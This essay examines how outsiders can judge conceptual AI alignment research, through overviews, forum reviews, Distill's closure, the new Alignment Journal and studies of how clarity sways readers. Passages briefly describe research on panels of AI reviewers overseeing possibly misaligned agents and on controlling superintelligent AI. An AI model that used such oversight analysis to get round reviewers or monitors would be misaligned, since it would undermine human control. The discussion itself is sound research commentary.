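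So outsiders can now judge the theory's aims, novelty and progress fairly well, but checking the mathematics is still harder. According to the winner, Kosoy thought that only three people in the world fully understood the original sequence. The prize money was also small for the work involved. One commenter on the job advertisement had guessed that a few pieces of work of 100 hours each might require $50,000 to $100,000.

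### A map of the field

Overview posts cover many agendas briefly. Arb Research has published three yearly editions of its "Shallow review of technical AI safety", most recently for the year to 30 November 2025. The reviewers started with more than 2,000 links and kept about 700, which they sorted by research agenda. Each entry describes the agenda and records who works on it, what they have produced and how success would help. The entry for natural abstractions contains the following.

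| Field | Natural abstractions |
|---|---|
| Theory of change | Find the concepts an AI uses, then inspect them or replace its goals with the user's values |
| General approach | Cognitive |
| Target case | Worst case |
| Some names | John Wentworth, Paul Colognese, David Lorell, Sam Eisenstat |
| Outputs | Eight papers, posts and talks, including *Natural Latents* |

Entries also have a field for published critiques and an estimate of how many people work on the agenda. They are a very good start for someone who has never heard of an agenda, and can also show where effort is going. Arb Research links agendas to a list of core alignment problems, and finds 24 that address how hard it is to specify human values but only six that address capable systems' tendency to resist correction.

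These numbers don't measure progress. The reviewers link an agenda to a problem when they guess that the agenda would help *if it succeeded*, so 24 hopeless agendas would count the same as 24 excellent ones. The list also includes outputs whether or not their theorems are true. The reviewers acknowledge that they aren't specialists in most of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's program officer spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda alone. The reviewers also try to include early work that is hard to understand, but admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems".

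An overview can contain errors that are obvious to someone who knows the work but not to newcomers, who need the overview most. After the 2025 edition came out, someone from AE Studio, one of the groups it covers, reported that the group's entry listed three outputs with correct links but apparently invented titles. It also listed a critique that didn't seem to exist, with a placeholder for a link. The reviewers said that they had written the review themselves and had disclosed how they used language models.

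### Voting after the excitement

LessWrong's annual review does try to judge quality. Each year, readers reconsider and vote on posts from an earlier year, and the site features about fifty of the highest-ranked. Posts from 2023 became eligible at the end of 2024. The delay gives people time to find mistakes or use an idea, and voters can take into account what happened after the initial enthusiasm. *Call For Distillers* went through this process with other posts from 2022, and the results came out in February 2024. During that review, someone published a list of posts ranked by how many later posts linked to them, which gave voters some evidence of which posts people had used.

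But the voters still come from the same community as the original readers, and the vote totals are as hard to interpret as ordinary forum votes. A high rank may mean that a post introduced a useful phrase. Written reviews are more informative because reviewers can judge a post's correctness separately from its usefulness. In a review of the 2023 natural abstractions post, for instance, one of its authors defended the post's criticisms but doubted that it had been very useful.

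LessWrong also links to prediction markets on whether a new post will reach the top fifty. If these markets are accurate, readers don't have to wait a year for a signal. But traders are predicting the vote, so they have no reason to correct a mistake they expect the voters to share.

A year is also a short time for some conceptual work. Kosoy and Appel began publishing on infra-Bayesianism in 2020, and people were still writing introductions to it five years later. By contrast, Harwood and Gillen found the error in the natural latents theorem within about two months, well before any annual vote.

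## Can a journal reward explanation and publish useful judgements?

Contests and courses produced many explanations, but few people made careers of writing them. Distill, a journal Olah helped to run, was meant to change this. It published explanations of machine learning as research papers from 2017 to 2021. Its editors then stopped and explained why in some detail. In 2026 another group announced the Alignment Journal, which is starting with conceptual and theoretical work. The group will accept some explanations and plans to publish a reviewer's short account of each paper to help people decide whether to read it.

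### Explanations as publications

Distill (2021), the editors' closing statement, describes the journal as an adapter between academic and online publishing. Researchers got little academic credit for an interactive article or a good set of diagrams because these didn't count as real publications. If a peer-reviewed journal published them, authors would get the usual credit, and more people would make them.

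One early article, by Gabriel Goh, explains momentum, a technique that speeds up model training by carrying part of each adjustment into the next. Readers can change the settings in its diagrams and see the effect. According to Distill (2018), a progress report, Goh found gaps in his own thinking while turning his mental picture into a working diagram, and learned that momentum evens out training's progress in different directions in ways he hadn't expected.

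In a little over a year, Distill's 12 papers drew more than a million readers and averaged 23 citations. The editors noted that this average would put the journal in the top 2% of indexed journals, but added that the comparison favored a journal that published so few papers. They also let anyone follow the peer review online. About 6,000 readers, or 3% of those who saw the links, opened notebooks that let them rerun an article's code in a browser.

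Distill's editors found it hard to judge explanations. The journal offered a prize in 2018 and received 59 submissions, including several lecture series that ran for many hours. The editors had no good process for evaluating these and hadn't awarded the prize by August. They partly blamed their own perfectionism and hoped to choose a winner by Thanksgiving.

Editing was harder still, because most researchers lacked the design skills for a Distill article. Volunteer editors helped them, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article. By Olah and Carter's arithmetic, this was an excellent use of time. The 12 papers had a million readers, or more than 80,000 each on average, so 80 hours of editing would save as much time as it took if each reader saved about three and a half seconds. But the editors, who did this work on top of their normal jobs, didn't get that time back.

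### Why the editors stopped

In July 2021 the editors announced a one-year break that they might extend indefinitely. They no longer believed the theory behind the journal. They thought open-minded institutions would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and conservative ones wouldn't change their minds because it had appeared in Distill. Authors were also held back less by the lack of a venue than by the work itself, which took a great deal of effort and an unusual combination of scientific and design skills. A journal couldn't supply these just by agreeing to publish the result.

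A journal could supply some of the effort of explanation through its editors, but Distill gives this editorial work as one of the main causes of its troubles. On some early articles, editors spent more than 50 hours improving diagrams and prose, about as much work as writing a short article of their own. Their advice often came too late, because authors had already settled the basic structure before submitting. The editors also had to help whoever submitted an article, whereas a good mentor would choose a few people with similar interests and start early.

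Worse, an editor who had helped an author for weeks might have to reject the article. The 2018 report described these "paralyzing dual roles", and the journal changed its review process that year, but the conflict remained in 2021. Some editors contributed so much that authors offered to make them co-authors. An editor who accepted could no longer judge the article independently, and critics already complained that Distill published too many articles by its own editors. The editors turned down several of their own pieces for this reason, although they thought readers would have valued them.

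Several volunteers burned out. The editors blamed conflicting goals and standards that nobody could meet, and admitted that their reviews had become as slow as those of an ordinary journal. They based their verdict against the theory on experience, and gave no figures on how publishing in Distill affected authors' careers. But the verdict is more believable because they had good reason to want the theory to be true.

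Distill's editors recommended that most authors publish their own work and ask colleagues for comments. Authors have a strong incentive to organize these comments quickly, and colleagues can concentrate on being helpful because they don't have to decide whether to accept the paper. The editors thought formal review was better suited to controversial and important papers. When Distill published discussions of such papers, reviewers put in orders of magnitude more effort because they expected the community to care. The editors wrote that most other papers interest only a handful of researchers, the same people a journal will ask to review them.

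Much conceptual alignment work has a small audience. Three reviewers could be a third of the people who work on natural abstractions, for example. A journal that only published what these people already thought would waste their time, so the case for a journal depends on readers outside the group, such as funders and researchers in neighbouring fields.

### A trial run

The Alignment Journal grew out of ILIAD, a series of conferences on the theory of alignment. About 120 people attended the first one in 2024, and the organizers decided to publish some of the papers. Proceedings of ILIAD, their account of the experiment, describes the problems they had. The first issue contained nine papers and took more than eight months. The organizers randomly assigned two reviews to each person who submitted a paper, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organizers also found it hard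 to apply a consistent standard, and the work was a burden because it was nobody's main job.

They were nevertheless satisfied with the quality of the papers and tried again with the 2025 conference, ODYSSEY. They said Distill had inspired them, but they were keeping in mind why it closed. They intended to separate mentoring from editorial decisions once they had enough papers to do so. They offered to pay ODYSSEY's reviewers and asked one reviewer of each accepted paper to write an abstract for its readers.

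### "Precise enough to be wrong"

The first announcement, *An alignment journal*, describes the work that the new journal should serve, which needs a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but has little chance at a machine-learning conference because it doesn't improve benchmark scores. In September 2026 the Alignment Journal explained that a paper's main claim should still matter if one deletes the particular model, dataset or benchmark in it. The claim may be, for example, a theorem, a formal framework, a protocol with an analysed guarantee, or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong".

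Wentworth and Lorell's resampling theorem, which set a definite limit on an error, met this standard but was wrong. Wentworth's slogan about markets and agents met the standard only after Soares worked out its assumptions.

A more current example, one of the first papers under review at the Alignment Journal, is about when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions, even if no reviewer shares the goals of that AI's owner. Suppose the owner values apples and pears equally. One reviewer cares only about apples and the other only about pears, and each honestly reports whether a proposed action gives it more of its fruit. If the owner requires both to approve, no approved action can leave the owner worse off. If one approval is enough, the apple reviewer can approve an action that gains one apple and loses five pears. With two reviewers of each kind, the owner can safely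 ignore one objection, because at least one reviewer of each kind will still have approved.

The paper gives an exact general condition for tolerating *k* objections. Whichever *k* reviewers are removed, the owner's utility must still equal some weighted sum of the remaining reviewers' utilities, with no negative weights, plus a term that is never negative for any possible proposal. A critic could refute this by finding one panel that meets the condition but approves a harmful action.

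### Three criteria

The journal judges papers by their correctness, insight and value. *Correctness* covers proofs, methods and arguments, and also how authors present caveats. The more serious a caveat is, the more prominently authors must state it, if necessary in the abstract. This rule would have helped readers who mistook Wentworth's provisional results for finished ones.

A paper offers *insight* if it improves people's understanding of intelligent systems in a principled way. The paper doesn't have to be new in the strict scientific sense. The Alignment Journal says it will accept work that translates or synthesizes existing ideas if the work meets the other criteria. The editors will reject "surveys without deep synthesis" without sending them to reviewers. The 2023 distillation of natural abstractions would probably count as synthesis. The much briefer entries in Arb Research's overviews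 probably would not, although more people may find them useful.

The test of *value* is whether the paper is the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. This is narrower than asking whether the work would make AI safer. According to the first announcement, it is neither feasible nor appropriate for an academic journal to be too certain about a paper's long-term effects on the world. That is reasonable, but the test leaves out the question MIRI's reviewers disagreed about most persistently. MIRI's theorem-prover paper could easily have been the best thing for a few specialists to read, whether or not future AI would reason by proving theorems.

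The journal also welcomes negative results, including counterexamples, refutations of published work and failed attempts at formalization, if the author can explain why they failed. Harwood and Gillen's work on natural latents would fit this description well. But with some exceptions, authors must first post their paper on one of five recognized preprint sites, so somebody would have to turn a forum comment into a manuscript. Very speculative philosophy may also be hard to publish there. When a reader asked about it, one organizer called it a big question and invited people to compile examples of philosophy the journal should publish.

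### An abstract from the reviewer

In ordinary confidential review, several experts may spend days on a paper and the public learns only that the journal accepted it. A journal can publish the whole discussion instead, but then people become less honest and more defensive, and readers have to follow arguments that the participants later settled. In its April 2026 plans, the Alignment Journal proposed a compromise, the *reviewer abstract*, which it now calls a review summary.

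The editor chooses one reviewer to write it, and that reviewer can use text from anyone who took part in the review, including the author. The instructions for ODYSSEY suggested 150 to 500 words on the paper's contents, strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. They told reviewers to avoid overall verdicts and to describe each deficiency instead of calling something weak. Readers should be able to decide from the reasons given, without trusting the reviewer. Any reviewer may sign the finished text.

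The organizers considered asking editors to write these abstracts. An editor might summarize the discussion more neutrally, because a reviewer may just repeat their own first report. But the editors are unpaid and don't study the papers as closely, so the organizers chose reviewers.

### Demski's paper, described twice

Abram Demski's ODYSSEY paper, *Communication & Trust*, is about updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses a policy in advance and doesn't abandon it when it learns more. A standard example shows why an agent might want this. A reliable predictor flips a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying, so an ordinary agent refuses. But before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth

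0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

The ordinary agent therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before the flip. An agent that follows UDT would have planned to pay all along. A decision theory is *reflectively consistent* if, roughly, an agent that follows it would choose to keep it.

Demski's own abstract is mostly history. Yudkowsky suggested reflective consistency as a test, Wei Dai proposed UDT in response, and a 2025 paper gave the first published proofs that UDT passes, but they relied on unsatisfyingly strong assumptions. Demski then offers "a new attempt", in which an agent can send messages to itself at other moments, giving it less reason to rewrite itself. The abstract also names three earlier works that inspired the formalism. A specialist could probably tell from it how the paper relates to earlier work, but nobody could learn what Demski proved.

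The reviewer, Daniel Alexander Herrmann, begins with Demski's formal definition of a *fair* decision problem. Demski's abstract doesn't mention this definition, but Herrmann thinks it may be the paper's more significant contribution. A problem that fined every agent using UDT, whatever the agent chose, would not test the quality of UDT's choices. Researchers who want to compare decision theories need to exclude such problems, and Herrmann thinks an agreed definition might help them make progress.

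Herrmann then describes the two main theorems. The first shows that in certain fair problems, an agent using UDT never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, as long as it trusts itself to follow its own advice. The second gives conditions under which this trust is self-fulfilling and therefore justified. This description lets a reader see that the second theorem is there to justify the trust the first depends on.

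The warnings may be even more useful. Herrmann writes that these theorems also rely on strong assumptions, which matters because Demski criticizes the earlier proofs for this in the abstract. Readers who hope for new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic". The agent's different instances must be able to recognize one another and coordinate. In one problem, one copy of an agent sees red and another sees green. The formalism treats this the same as a single agent that could have seen either colour but sees only one. This suits UDT better than it suits theories in which an agent updates on what it sees, so the framework can't easily be used to compare the two kinds of theory neutrally.

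Someone could use this to decide in a few minutes whether to spend days on a dense paper. It would help them judge correctness by showing which assumptions to examine, and novelty by separating the new definition from the unsurprising proofs. But Herrmann doesn't report whether anyone checked the proofs line by line, and he discusses the paper's importance only for decision theory. A funder would still have to find out elsewhere whether better decision theory would make AI safer.

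The Alignment Journal published two other examples. An anonymous reviewer called a result by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson about random neural networks a "fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. In a review of Aryeh Brill's model of how general abilities appear as AI systems grow, Rif A. Saurous pointed out that nothing in the model learns and that the paper doesn't explain why these abilities appear so suddenly. The examples are probably better than average because the organizers chose them to advertise the idea, but none of them offers only praise.

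### What a review would pay

Reviewers are usually unpaid, and the organizers think this is why many reviews are late or superficial. They proposed a base payment of $100 plus $20 per page, doubled for an excellent review. A reviewer would also get $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract.

| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with abstract |
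|---|---|---|
| Base payment | $500 | $500 |
| Quality bonus | – | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | – | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

Two standard reviews and one excellent one would cost $2,700, close to the average of about $3,000 per paper that the organizers consider reasonable. They compare this with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce. ODYSSEY was much cheaper, offering $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the abstract. With an average of two and a half reviews at $300 each, a paper cost about $850. As of April 2026, the organizers had not yet made these payments or asked reviewers for their opinion of the amounts.

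The proposed scale rewards quality more than speed, since an excellent review of this paper earns as much extra as finishing five weeks sooner. It may still pay too little for the most valuable kind of checking. Harwood and Gillen needed about 20 hours to find the flaw in the resampling theorem, and for that much work the two payments in the table come to $30 and $75 an hour. The page count also excludes appendices, where authors often put their proofs, so checking 30 pages of proofs there would add nothing to a reviewer's base pay. The organizers have considered counting "effective" pages in such cases, and they probably should.

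A medical journal offered payment to some of the people it invited to review, and 50% of them completed a review, compared with 42% of those who weren't offered payment. The paid group's reviews also came back about a day sooner, but editors rated the two groups' reviews equally good. The Alignment Journal's quality bonus might produce better reviews if editors can recognize an excellent review of a subject they may know less well than the reviewer does. The organizers worry that editors might favour their friends or that reviewers might dispute their ratings, and they are prepared to change or abandon the payments. Some reviewers, including many government employees, can't accept money, so the journal would offer to donate their fee to charity.

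At ODYSSEY, reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to reply to authors after the conference. The organizers couldn't tell whether the first reports were prompt because of the money or because of the conference deadline.

### Distill's problems again

The new journal avoids some of Distill's problems. It doesn't plan to publish interactive articles, so authors don't need to be designers and editors don't need to teach them design. Most of its papers will look ordinary, which should make them easier for conservative institutions to accept. Its senior editors include professors at MIT and Stanford, and one of its seven advisers is Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. This may impress a hiring committee for a while, but Distill's editors would presumably warn that a venue's prestige changes few minds about an unusual article, and a work of synthesis is still unusual.

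The journal also does little about the shortage of people who can explain difficult ideas well. Someone who spends 400 hours on a distillation gets a publication, as a Distill author did, but no money. The journal does pay for reviewer abstracts, which are much smaller pieces of explanation. This is probably the better approach, because the reviewer has already done most of the reading, and writing 500 words takes far less skill than designing an interactive article.

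Editor burnout looks like the most serious risk. Distill's editors burned out, and the Alignment Journal pays reviewers but, under the April plan, not editors. Its editors have to find reviewers, keep discussions moving, rate each report and help reviewers and authors agree on the abstract's wording. The journal has managing editors, a software lead and a head of operations to share the work, whereas volunteers ran Distill. The eight senior editors can also recruit other researchers to handle individual papers. But ILIAD's organizers found nine papers burdensome, and a successful journal would attract many more.

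Small fields create conflicts of interest too. Vanessa Kosoy is a senior editor, and if someone submitted a distillation of infra-Bayesianism, she would be the editor best able to judge it, even though it explained her own work. The journal could ask someone else to handle the paper, as Distill did in similar cases, but few other people know the theory well enough. As of April, the organizers had not yet decided on a conflict-of-interest policy. Members of the advisory board may hear authors' complaints against editors.

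### Judgements that stay private

Only accepted papers get a reviewer abstract. The journal planned to list papers publicly once they passed an initial check, so a reader could work out that a paper had gone to reviewers but was never published. The reader wouldn't learn whether the reviewers had found a fatal error, they had thought the result was dull, or the author had withdrawn the paper. Authors have to post a preprint before they submit, so a rejected paper will usually stay online without the reviewers' objections.

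Keeping rejections quiet is a weakness for people who want to judge the work, because they need warnings about bad papers at least as much as guidance on good ones. If Wentworth and Lorell had submitted the resampling theorem and a reviewer had found the flaw, the journal would have rejected the paper and told only them why. On LessWrong, Harwood and Gillen reported the flaw in a comment under the theorem, where later readers could see it. Under the April plan, reviewers could adapt their comments and post them elsewhere, but they would earn nothing extra and might make an enemy. The organizers want to keep rejections quiet because authors from fields that are not used to open review may not submit if they expect a public failure.

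Authors also have a partial veto over the reviewer abstracts of accepted papers. They don't have to agree with the abstract, but if they can't get the reviewer or the editors to change it, they can withdraw the paper, and then the journal publishes nothing. Everyone would regret losing a paper after months of review, so the editor will look for wording both sides can accept. To reach it, a reviewer may soften a criticism or leave it out, and readers won't know. The organizers expected conflict over this at ODYSSEY and saw very little. The authors may have been reasonable, or the reviewers gentle.

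A single abstract can also hide disagreement among the reviewers. Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers gave very different estimates of how hard MIRI's late-feedback results were to derive, and seeing both estimates showed readers how uncertain such judgements are. A reviewer summarizing the discussion might have written only that the results were not very hard to derive.

The journal has promised to publish figures on its speed, its reviewers' workload and its authors' satisfaction. These should show whether it is running well, but it could do well on all of them while its reviewers missed errors. It would be useful to know how many accepted papers later turned out to contain serious mistakes, and whether the reviewer abstracts had pointed to the assumptions that failed.

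### The first submissions

One of the organizers had said submissions might begin in April 2026 at the earliest. In September the journal, funded for its first year by the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, began inviting selected authors. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could now submit a paper.

At that point the front page of the Alignment Journal listed four papers under review and no published ones.

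| Paper | Subject | Reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents* | When a panel of imperfect AI reviewers is safe | 0 of 2 |
| *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* | When nearly correct goals lead to catastrophe | 0 of 2 |
| *General Agents Contain World Models* | Whether a capable agent must have a model of its surroundings | 1 of 2 |
| *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review* | The limits of more than 20 proposals for controlling superintelligent AI | 2 of 3 |

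The first three make formal claims of the kind the journal asked for. The third extends an earlier theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything around them. The "anti-literature review" is closer to distillation and will be an early test of how the journal distinguishes a synthesis from a survey. It had attracted the most reviewers, perhaps because far more people can judge a critical overview than a new theorem.

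The organizers hope to eventually publish papers about a month after submission, though they don't expect to be that fast at first. Half of the listed papers are still waiting for a first reviewer, so finding qualified people may take much of that month.

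## Does clear writing make weak work look better than it is?

Distillation contests and the Alignment Journal both rest on the hope that readers judge an idea more accurately when it is explained well. But a good explanation might just make them like the idea more. Suppose an editor improves the writing in ten papers, five of which contain serious mistakes, and reviewers then rate all ten a point higher. The reviewers are no better at picking out the five bad papers. Most experiments on how writing affects readers measure ratings or confidence, so they can't show whether judgement improved.

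### Six hours of editing

The best evidence about expert readers comes from economics. In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) collected 30 papers by PhD students at New Zealand universities. Two professional editors spent about six hours in total on each paper, mostly on the title, abstract and introduction. The editors weren't economists and were told not to change the content, and the students checked that the meaning hadn't changed. Thirty economists then each judged five original papers and five edited ones. None of the economists saw both versions of a paper or knew that some papers had been edited.

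The economists rated the edited versions 0.4 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, or 0.2 standard deviations. Their average chance of accepting a paper for a conference rose by 8.4 percentage points, from about 59%. They also rated the edited papers' chance of getting into a good journal 4.1 points higher. For comparison, Feld and colleagues cite a 3.7-point advantage at one economics journal for authors who had once been an editor's colleague. The conference gain looked larger for the 15 worst-written papers (11 points, against 6 for the rest), but the difference could easily be chance.

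Presentation alone changed expert ratings, but it is harder to say whether better writing made them more accurate. Suppose a strong paper in bad prose gets a 5 and a mediocre paper in good prose gets a 6. If editing lifts the strong paper to 7, the economists now rank the two correctly. But if the badly written paper is also the weaker one, the same edit makes them rank the two incorrectly. Feld and colleagues had no independent measure of the papers' quality, so their results are consistent with either outcome.

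The economists also spent a median of four and a half minutes on each paper, which is a fair model of how a conference committee or a busy funder reads, but not of how a reviewer works through the proofs. Language editing changes a paper much less than distillation does. A distiller who reduces a claim to a minimal example may expose an error that language editing would leave in place.

Clearer writing can produce real understanding too. Feld and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment in which undergraduates read improved abstracts from physics, politics and the health sciences. The students understood the improved versions better and were more confident in their understanding, so at least some of the extra confidence was justified.

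### Easy words, confident readers

Non-experts can become more confident than they should. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) reports a study of 43 students in Germany who strongly believed that humans cause climate change and didn't study a related science. Each student read four short texts. Two gave human causes for climate change, such as methane emissions, and two gave natural causes, such as cycles in the sun's activity. In each pair, one text was full of technical terms and abbreviations, and the other used everyday words.

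The wording mattered when the text agreed with what the students already believed. These are their average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| After a text that fitted their beliefs | Easy version | Difficult version |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Trust in their own judgement | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Wish to consult an expert | 3.9 | 4.9 |

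When the text contradicted readers' beliefs, easy wording made no significant difference to any of these. The study was small, and the evidence that beliefs changed the effect of easy wording on agreement with the claim was only borderline. But if the pattern holds for research, a very clear account of an agenda is most likely to mislead readers who already hope the agenda is right.

Researchers have found the basic effect many times. In earlier experiments, people agreed more with medical claims when the arguments for them used simple words, even if the source was obviously unreliable. Warnings that the topic was complex or controversial weakened the effect but didn't remove it. Many of those claims were fictitious, so readers can't have agreed more because they understood the facts better.

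Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, found a similar effect with animated videos. They showed 179 students from outside psychology four video summaries of psychology studies, in either plain or scientific language. The students who got plain language found the studies more credible (5.2 against 4.6 out of 7) and felt more able to evaluate them (3.5 against 3.1). Some students first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video explaining this bias and how to resist it, but it made no detectable difference, so warning readers about clear writing probably doesn't help much. These were real published studies, though, so finding them more credible wasn't necessarily a mistake.

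### A feeling that ends the search

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), explains why this sort of confidence could be dangerous. People can't investigate everything fully, so they need a quick way to decide when they have thought enough. Nguyen suggests that they often go by feeling: they keep thinking while they are confused and stop when things seem clear. But people can feel that they understand something when they don't, so anyone who can produce that feeling can get them to stop before they find the flaws.

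Nguyen argues that the way to fake understanding is to imitate what real understanding lets people do: sort new cases quickly, see how facts connect and explain things to others. A conspiracy theory offers all of this because it has a ready explanation for every event, including outsiders' disagreement. Its inventor also has an advantage over honest researchers, who have to fit their account to the world rather than choose the most satisfying one. People can also be misled without anyone intending it. For example, officials may have good administrative reasons for giving each country a single quality-of-life score, and people may still find the ranking more convincing than it deserves.

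Conceptual alignment work seems fairly prone to looking better than it is when it is clearly written. A framework that sorts every possible AI failure into four types will be pleasant to use whether or not the types matter. Nguyen points out that engineers with a bad theory of bridges find out when the bridges fall, whereas people reasoning about morality get no such warning. Researchers theorizing about AI systems that don't exist yet mostly get no warning either.

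Nguyen also cites an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who found that trusting ideas that are easy to process works well if most of the statements people encounter are true. That assumption is a poor one for proposed solutions to hard problems. No entry in ARC's contest solved the diamond problem, so a reader who believed the clearest entry would have been wrong.

Nguyen calls the account a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing, and the evidence on whether clarity makes people stop inquiring is mixed. Scharrer's students were less keen to look for more information after an easy text that fitted their beliefs (5.0 versus 5.6). But Salzmann's viewers were about equally willing to look further after either kind of video, and an earlier study that Salzmann and colleagues discuss found that plain summaries made people more interested in the full paper, as a distillation should.

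The argument is also mainly about quick, everyday decisions. In a footnote, Nguyen concedes that communities of researchers with generations to get things right might do better to ignore the feeling and rely on tests. A reviewer with a month to spend on one paper is somewhat like those communities, but a funder with thirty proposals to read by Friday is much closer to the everyday case.

### Writing an explanation and reading one

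Trying to explain something seems to reduce false confidence. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth* and found that people overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

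Later researchers have also found the illusion. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024), for example, reports three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports that trying to explain one phenomenon also makes people more modest about their understanding of an unrelated one. Part of the illusion may come from people misunderstanding the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people who know how to operate a device may mistake this for knowing how its parts work. Similarly, a reader who has learned to use the phrase "natural latent" in conversation could feel able to assess a theorem about one.

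If this carries over to research, distillation may improve the distiller's judgement more than the reader's. The distiller has to write out every step and so runs into the gaps, as Goh did when building diagrams for Distill, while the reader can accept the finished explanation without working through each step. Even Harwood and Gillen trusted the resampling proof until they found counterexamples in their search.

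Readers can get some of the distiller's advantage by putting the text away and trying to reconstruct the argument, or by working out their own example. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) recommends that scientists adopt the more formal habits of preregistration (committing to predictions and methods before seeing the data) and mathematical modelling. Both make it easier to discover that one was wrong. A distillation gives its readers the same opportunity by including a definite prediction or a number to check, not by replacing jargon with everyday words.

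### Looking deep and looking obvious

Obscure writing can also make work look better than it is. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate two published abstracts, one about food-sharing among islanders and the other about job seekers with criminal records. Eriksson chose one of the two at random and added a sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation made no sense there, but it raised the abstract's rating by an average of 4.7 points out of 100.

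| Subject of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The results for medicine and for mathematics, science and technology are too close to zero to mean much. This experiment comes closer to measuring accuracy than the experiments on easy texts do, because a meaningless equation can't have made the research better. General experience with research didn't weaken the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suspects that training in mathematics protected the scientists, but didn't test this separately.

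Mathematical training may protect people less well when the formulas are real but hard to follow, as the winner of the infra-Bayesianism contest discovered.

Nobody has fully reconciled the findings that simple words raise ratings and that impressive words do. Feld and colleagues describe a 1980 study by Armstrong, who rewrote the conclusions of four management papers and found that experts rated the clearer versions lower. They think their own study, which used 30 papers and professional editors, is better designed, and they note that attitudes to plain writing have changed since Armstrong's. Salzmann and colleagues review experiments in which references and details of method made a text more credible to lay readers, and others in which simplicity did. An author might well benefit from both by following an easy introduction with pages of equations.

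Clarity can also make good conceptual work look weaker than it is. In the *Statement on Conceptual Contributions in Theory* (2008), ten theoretical computer scientists, including Scott Aaronson, Shafi Goldwasser and Richard Karp, complained that the committees choosing papers for their field's conferences gave too little weight to concepts and treated technical simplicity as a drawback. They described conceptual contributions as those that one can explain briefly, with little notation, and that still change how people see a subject. Once experts have absorbed such an idea, it seems obvious to them, and they forget that it wasn't obvious before. The statement recommends asking anyone who dismisses a paper as obvious, "was it obvious to you before reading this article?"

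In *What's wrong with STOC/FOCS?* (2009), Oded Goldreich, one of the ten, argued that committees at these two leading theory conferences preferred papers of average technical difficulty to easier ones with a much more important message. He was then helping to start a new conference that would give more weight to the message. The 2008 statement doesn't name any good paper that a committee rejected for being simple, so it is better evidence that experienced researchers worried about such rejections than of how often they happened.

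The worry does fit the reviews of MIRI's late-feedback paper. Both outside reviewers read the derivation before estimating how long it would take someone to produce, and a better explanation would probably have lowered both estimates. Judges could counter this by trying the problem first. Someone who has spent an hour trying to say what makes a decision problem fair will have a better idea of how valuable Demski's definition is.

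Clarity could therefore make an argument seem both more likely to be correct and less of an achievement. A single rating of overall quality would mix the two effects.

### An experiment with known answers

Nobody seems to have tested whether distillation helps experts judge conceptual alignment work. An experiment could borrow the design of *Writing Matters* but use arguments already known to be sound or flawed. Researchers would collect short arguments that specialists had checked thoroughly and plant a serious flaw in half of them, for example by removing an assumption that the conclusion needs. Distillers who didn't know which arguments were flawed would write a clear version of each. They would report any flaw they noticed separately, without repairing or hiding it in their version. Those reports would also show how many errors people find just by writing the explanation.

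Each judge would read some arguments in their original form and others in distilled form, but never both versions of the same one. The judges wouldn't know who had written the arguments or which ones contained flaws. They would estimate the probability that each argument was sound, rate its novelty and importance separately, and point out any flaws they found.

The table shows invented results. The error is the average squared difference between the probability judges gave that an argument was sound and the truth, which is 1 for a sound argument and 0 for a flawed one. Lower is better, and a judge who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

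| | Probability given to sound arguments | Probability given to flawed arguments | Average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original versions | 60% | 50% | 55% | 0.205 |
| Distilled, if everything just looks better | 75% | 65% | 70% | 0.243 |
| Distilled, if judges find more flaws | 65% | 30% | 47.5% | 0.106 |

After distillation, the judges in the second row were less accurate, and those in the third made about half their original error. Someone who looked only at the averages would conclude the opposite, that distillation had helped in the second row and hurt in the third.

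The experiment would need about 47 judges reading eight arguments each, assuming they find 30% of the flaws in the original versions and 50% in the distilled ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 93 judgements of flawed arguments in each version. Adding as many judgements of sound arguments brings the total to 372. The true number would be somewhat higher because some flaws are easier to spot than others.

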